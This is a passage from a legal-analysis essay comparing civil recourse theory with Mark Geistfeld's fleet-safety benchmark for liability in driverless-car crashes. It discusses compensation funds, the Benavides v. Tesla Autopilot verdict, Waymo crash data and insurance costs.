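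Goldberg and Zipursky would probably ask whether courts have recognized a duty not to delegate care to machines. The blasting cases offer some support for such a duty, but courts usually explain them by the unusual danger of explosives, and a driverless taxi that is safer than a human driver does not present that kind of danger. Tilley's proposal seems closer to creating a new wrong than to describing an existing one.

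For driverless cars, its practical effect would be close to enterprise liability, which Goldberg and Zipursky's argument does not support. Logue openly defends that result on deterrence grounds in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, partly because they can respond to liability in ways that consumers can't. The pedestrian would receive compensation without having to show that the company wronged her.

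### What a fund would replace

A fund could also pay her without a finding of wrongdoing. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a fund for highly automated vehicles, financed by manufacturers, that would compensate people for bodily injuries in place of tort claims. Abraham and Sharkey later argued in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that negligence, products liability, strict liability and schemes created by legislatures should each govern some uses of AI or some kinds of harm.

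Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that no-fault schemes can provide a swift remedy. For someone with a broken leg and no income, quick payment may be worth more than the chance of a larger award several years later. A no-fault scheme would also spare her the expense of proving how a vision model works.

If a compensation fund replaced lawsuits over driverless car crashes, an injured person would lose the power to make the company answer to her. In the federal vaccine injury program, the respondent is the government rather than the manufacturer. The money comes from a tax on vaccines, and compensation for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000. A fund for driverless cars could be more generous, but a claimant who only has to prove her injury would have no reason to demand the company's internal records. No jury would decide whether the company had behaved badly.

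On the civil recourse view, the seriousness of this loss depends on why the car hit her. If nobody wronged her, she had no right of redress to lose, and the fund leaves her better off. If the company knew about the fault and kept its cars on the road, the fund takes away a claim that Goldberg and Zipursky think she is entitled to. A fund that covers every crash treats the two cases alike. Limiting it to crashes in which nobody did wrong would require investigating each crash, which would bring back much of the expense.

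A legislature could avoid this choice by letting victims take the fund's money or sue. The vaccine program partly does this, since claimants must apply to it first but can reject its award and sue. Even then, federal law bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. A similar restriction for driverless cars would bar the claim that the pedestrian with the mirror would most want to bring.

### Benavides v. Tesla

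The Autopilot lawsuit that Bloom oversaw involved a driver as well as a manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road. McGee pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

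According to Bloom's order, the Tesla had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible alert about them and did not apply its emergency brakes. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet let them turn it on elsewhere. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months and often restarted Autopilot after stopping briefly.

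Bloom dismissed two of the four claims that Benavides's estate and Angulo brought, the manufacturing claim and one for negligent misrepresentation. The misrepresentation claim failed because there was no evidence that the victims had encountered or relied on Tesla's statements about Autopilot. This fits Cardozo's rule, because even if Tesla misled McGee, that did not by itself give the people he hit a misrepresentation claim.

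The strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn went to trial. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that braking for false hazards could cause other crashes.

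In August 2025 the jury found McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla must pay $19.5 million in compensatory damages to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The victims could recover because they were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states, a driver who was 67% responsible would have collected nothing from Tesla.

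The jury could have awarded compensatory damages without finding Tesla careless, since neither claim required proof of carelessness. On Goldberg and Zipursky's view, the award would still reflect a wrong to Benavides and Angulo. The division of responsibility also suggests that the jury saw two parties at fault, and did not hold Tesla liable simply because its car was involved.

The punitive award is much clearer evidence of wrongdoing. Bloom explained that Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for such an award, and that a carmaker must have shown "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". She thought a jury could find this because federal crash investigators had recommended limiting systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not done so despite evidence that it could. A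 Florida appeals court had ruled out punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, but Bloom said the record in that case lacked such evidence. The case before Bloom therefore resembles that of the taxi company that knew about a fault, and offers little guidance on the mirror.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending there in August.

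Much of the dispute on appeal concerns whether Tesla deserved punishment. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting the company, contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit would be about $128 million. If the court removed only the punitive award, Tesla would still owe $42.6 million for a defective design or an inadequate warning, but no finding that it had been reckless would remain.

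## Mark Geistfeld's approach to AI and driverless car liability, and how it differs

Geistfeld thinks courts can apply existing rules to cases like *Benavides*, in which a human driver was supposed to watch the road. His 2017 article "A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles" therefore concentrates on cars that need no driver. He expected these cars to prevent thousands of deaths and worried that uncertainty about liability was delaying them. Pankey (2023), in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, largely endorses his proposals but suspects that cost and public distrust also slowed the technology.

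### One driver for the whole fleet

After an ordinary crash, a court looks at what one driver did. Geistfeld would instead judge a driverless system's driving by data for its whole fleet, whatever the circumstances of the particular crash, provided the system was working as its engineers built it. His reason is that every car in the fleet runs the same operating system, which he likens to a single driver. Software that misjudged a pedestrian at one crosswalk would presumably have made the same mistake in any other car in the fleet.

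This means rejecting the reasonable-driver standard that Gurney proposed. The show notes for Geistfeld's interview on the law firm Tucker Ellis' podcast, *How Novel Is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, list that standard among other scholars' mistakes. One reason to agree with him is that software and people make different mistakes. A driving system might fail to detect a mirror that a careful driver would notice, but it never gets drunk or falls asleep. If a court compared the system with a careful driver one crash at a time, it would consider the missed mirror but not the drunk-driving crashes that the software prevented.

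Geistfeld's benchmark is that a manufacturer has met its duty to design reasonably safe driving software if testing before sale shows that the fleet performs "at least twice as safely as conventional vehicles". Waymo's cars seem to clear it easily. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The benchmark would allow 2.03. (Those cars were already in service, whereas Geistfeld's test uses data from before the launch.)

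An average can hide differences between cities, though. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports Insurance Institute for Highway Safety findings that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. To be twice as safe, a fleet needs a rate at least 50% lower, so Waymo would fail on its San Francisco results alone. A pedestrian hit there could reasonably ask why crashes avoided in Phoenix should defeat her claim. Geistfeld would leave the details of testing, such as the mix of freeway and city driving, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, which could require separate results for each city.

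A fixed benchmark also gives manufacturers less reason to keep improving. Suppose a cheap change to the software would have prevented the crash with the mirror. Omitting it might be negligent under Posner's formula, but under Geistfeld's approach a manufacturer whose fleet is already twice as safe has done enough. Any further pressure to improve would have to come from competition, insurers or regulators.

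### Warnings, premiums and the claims that remain

Even a very safe fleet will have some crashes, and Geistfeld would require manufacturers to warn consumers about that risk. The warning would include the annual premium for insuring the car, which insurers could calculate from the fleet's record because the cars all drive alike. A buyer who saw premiums of $400 and $900 for two similar cars (invented figures) would know which was riskier.

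Insurers already have some of the data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars, which have modern driver-assistance features.

Geistfeld proposes that NHTSA turn the testing and disclosure requirements into federal rules. Pankey explains that Geistfeld would also require manufacturers to update their software when safety problems appear. In Pankey's example, a car hits a black cat on a black road, and the manufacturer sends a fix to the whole fleet. In most states, a company that followed the federal rules would also satisfy the matching tort duties. In the remaining states, the rules would override tort claims based on those duties.

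Manufacturers would still be liable in several situations:

- If hardware breaks or a programming error makes the software malfunction, strict products liability applies. It would generally apply to hacking too.
- If the design is not reasonably safe, or the warnings are inadequate for safe use, the victim has an ordinary products liability claim.
- If the manufacturer protects its customers at the expense of bystanders, the bystanders have a negligence claim.
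- If the manufacturer breaks the federal rules, the breach itself counts as negligence.

### Paying twice for insurance

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) answers the scholars who favor enterprise liability. Many of them think AI systems are too opaque for victims to prove carelessness or a defect. Abraham and Sharkey disagree, arguing in "Untangling AI Liability" that courts can decide whether a company acted reasonably, or whether its design was defective, without knowing how the system reached a decision.

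Geistfeld objects to the cost of insurance under enterprise liability. Suppose a taxi passenger breaks an arm and her health insurer pays the hospital. The taxi company's insurer would have to cover the same injury. She pays for both policies, through her health premiums and through higher fares.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that enterprise liability makes companies more careful and lowers each user's expected injury costs by $5 a year, but adds $8 to the cost of insurance. The user ends up $3 worse off, but would be $2 better off if the safety gain were $10. Geistfeld's argument therefore doesn't rule out enterprise liability in every case, but he expects the added insurance cost to be large because the rule would cover many more injuries.

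The policies overlap only partly, since people like Jones have no cover for lost income. Subrogation also returns some money to health insurers, which could lower their premiums, although collecting it costs money.

Logue draws the opposite conclusion from health and disability insurance. These insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid those products, and Logue would make companies bear the cost instead. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated, and point out that American cyber insurance has grown into a $16.5 billion business. But Geistfeld objects that liability insurance would cost too much, which could be true even if every company could buy it.

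His argument is weaker for pedestrians. Many of them also ride in the taxis, but those who never do would get safer streets while riders paid for them through higher fares.

### When every crash counts as a malfunction

Geistfeld's other 2026 article, "Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI", concerns the definition of a defect. The 1998 Restatement treats malfunctions, like manufacturing defects, as departures from what the manufacturer intended. This works well for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate in response to specific physical triggers. An airbag that meets its specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt.

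Developers usually define AI safety measures by a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". If the developer intends the car not to crash, every crash departs from that intention, and the company is strictly liable however carefully it designed the system. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". For example, if only one of two chatbot companies adds a filter for dangerous advice, the more careful company would face stricter liability when the filter misses something, because it failed to achieve what it intended, while the other company never intended to block anything.

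Geistfeld's remedy goes back to section 402A, which he argues, building on work by Michael Green, originally rested on a warranty in tort law. Unlike a warranty in a contract, this one protects people who did not buy from the manufacturer, and the manufacturer cannot disclaim it. A product is defective if it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. Consumers who have received an adequate warning don't expect a car never to crash, so a crash alone would not prove a defect.

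The danger may be smaller than Geistfeld fears, because courts can distinguish a design from the purpose behind it. A knife maker presumably hopes that nobody will get cut, but a cut alone doesn't show that the knife has a manufacturing defect. In *Benavides*, Bloom rejected the manufacturing claim without treating the crash itself as a departure from Tesla's design. But plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to try the argument, and other judges may accept it.

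### A warning the pedestrian never receives

The 2017 and 2026 proposals both rely on warnings to consumers. A buyer can compare premiums and choose a safer car, but a pedestrian can't, and it isn't obvious why a warning to the buyer should reduce what the pedestrian can claim.

Part of Geistfeld's answer may be the requirement to treat consumers and bystanders equally. If a company programmed its cars to protect passengers by swerving toward people on the sidewalk, those people could sue for negligence. Customers' demand for safety would then indirectly protect pedestrians too. But pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't get a ride in return for the risk.

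The premium could also help her if it reflected the danger to people outside the car, but this argument risks being circular, because liability insurance pays only when somebody is liable. If nobody is liable for the crash with the mirror, the premium won't include its cost and will understate the danger to pedestrians. A policy that paid them regardless of liability would solve this, though it would work much like a no-fault fund.

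Courts have been reluctant to treat bystanders as if they had accepted a buyer's risks. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California extended strict products liability to bystanders and suggested that they deserve more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product or choose a reputable manufacturer. A warning to the buyer has much the same effect as a disclaimer for someone who can't act on the warning, and Geistfeld's tort warranty does not allow disclaimers. He therefore needs another reason why the pedestrian should accept the risk. The most promising reason is that a fleet twice as safe as human drivers probably makes her safer too.

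### The four crashes compared

Neither Geistfeld nor Goldberg and Zipursky discuss the four versions of the taxi crash, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Why the taxi hit her | Goldberg and Zipursky | Geistfeld |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor had a loose connection | The companies that sold the defective product wronged her, even if they were careful | Strict liability, because the hardware malfunctioned |
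| A programming error made the car lose track of her | She has a good claim, whether the error is a manufacturing defect or a design defect | Strict liability, because the software malfunctioned |
| The company knew about the error and kept its cars on the road | Negligence, and perhaps recklessness | Strict liability for the error, and perhaps punitive damages |
| The vision model mistook a mirror for open road | Uncertain, because a jury might or might not find the car defective | No liability for the driving if the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional cars and consumers received an adequate warning |

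The results differ clearly only for the mirror. Goldberg and Zipursky would let a jury consider whether the car was defective, with the fleet's record as part of the evidence. Geistfeld would treat a good enough record as conclusive proof that the driving software was reasonably safe. His approach gives companies much more certainty but takes away the pedestrian's chance to persuade a jury.

Much therefore depends on whether a crash comes from a programming error or from the limits of a working system. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November after several entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. If a car had hit a road worker, however, the worker's lawyer would have called the driving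 a malfunction, and the company would have called it a risk that its warning covered. Engineers might not have been able to settle the dispute by finding a faulty line of code. Geistfeld's 2026 test avoids that search because it is based on how the car performed, but somebody would still have to decide what a consumer who had read the warning would expect near a construction site.

### The 18 crashes that remain

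Sataua also reports Waymo's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, puts the difference at 841 crashes and reports larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists. The two figures imply that Waymo's cars were still involved in about 185 injury crashes.

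Some people hurt in the 18 crashes would have no claim against Waymo under either account, because the figure covers every injury crash involving its cars. If a speeding driver runs into a stopped taxi, the injured passenger should sue that driver. If a bad sensor or a programming error caused the crash, both accounts would let the victim recover from the company responsible.

The two approaches differ on cases like that of the pedestrian with the mirror. Geistfeld could point out that 18 is far below the 50 that his benchmark allows, and that the fleet made her safer before the crash than human drivers would have. If the company also gave adequate warnings, it would owe her nothing more for the way the car drove, and she would have to rely on her own insurance.

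On Goldberg and Zipursky's view, the 82 crashes that didn't happen can't cancel a wrong to her. Software makes different mistakes than people do, so human drivers might never have hit her. The company would have to answer her claim in court, but it would owe damages only if she proved a defect or carelessness. She isn't guaranteed any money under either their account or Geistfeld's.

### Whether Geistfeld is mainly concerned with deterrence

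Geistfeld is only loosely a conventional deterrence theorist, although his benchmark makes him look like one. His insurance article asks whether enterprise liability would benefit the people whose rights it is supposed to protect, after counting both the safety they gain and the insurance they pay for. He treats this as a question of fairness as well as efficiency. Fairness and efficiency align most easily when the people at risk also pay for their protection, as passengers do, but they can diverge for a pedestrian who never takes a taxi.

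Geistfeld explains the deeper disagreement in his review of *Recognizing Wrongs*. He accepts that tort victims obtain redress from defendants who violated their rights, but he denies that this is the point of modern tort law. He argues that before governments could protect people, anyone who did not respond to an injury invited further attacks, so people had to defend their honor. The early common law treated injuries as mistreatment that called for a response. Physical security no longer depends on honor, so he thinks tort law now exists mainly to prevent and compensate injuries. He calls Goldberg and Zipursky's account faithful to the law's origins but "now anachronistic".

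In accident cases, Geistfeld would apply the idea of mistreatment only to highly culpable conduct, which courts punish with punitive damages. The punitive award in *Benavides* fits this view. He also observes that strict liability gives the victim a right to compensation and little else. We can't explain why she deserves a remedy by saying that someone violated that right unless we also know why she should have the right.

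This is a strong objection to saying that a careful tuna canner mistreated a child. But if tort law exists partly to compensate injuries, Geistfeld needs to explain why it gives the pedestrian with the mirror nothing. His best reply is that her own insurance can pay her more cheaply. That is probably true of her hospital bills, but less so of her lost wages.

### Markets, regulators and what companies choose to learn

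Polinsky and Shavell thought liability adds least where markets and regulators already make a product safe. Passengers put fairly strong market pressure on driverless taxis, because their crashes attract a lot of publicity and a nervous passenger can order a taxi with a driver. Pedestrians can't choose which cars pass them, so they fall under Polinsky and Shavell's exception for strangers.

Regulation is uneven. California's freeway ban led Waymo to pause driverless freeway rides nationwide, so regulators can act when they see a problem. Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, counts 38 states whose laws address liability coverage for autonomous vehicles, but insurance requirements do not test how well a car drives. At the federal level, Pankey describes a 2022 NHTSA rule that only adapted passenger protection standards to cars without steering wheels. Owens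 (2025), a former acting head of NHTSA who was then an executive at the autonomous vehicle company Nuro, was still calling for a modern federal framework in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. On this evidence, regulation only partly makes up for pedestrians' inability to apply market pressure.

Liability can also interfere with regulation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks. For example, the taxi company's knowledge of its programming error strengthens the pedestrian's case, so a company may feel safer if it never looks for errors. Strict liability reduces this problem because ignorance is no defense, but knowledge of an error can still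 lead to punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan writes about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and calls for regulation to check whether developers investigate risks properly. Within tort law, Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence, and would let a victim reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. Under a similar rule for driving software, the pedestrian with the mirror might get a hearing that she would not get under Geistfeld's benchmark.

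Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are the reporters for *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project the American Law Institute announced in 2024. It covers bodily injury and property damage, and will produce principles rather than a Restatement because, as Geistfeld explained, there are not yet enough court decisions to restate. The institute's Restatements have shaped products liability for decades, so judges may well consider its recommendations on AI.
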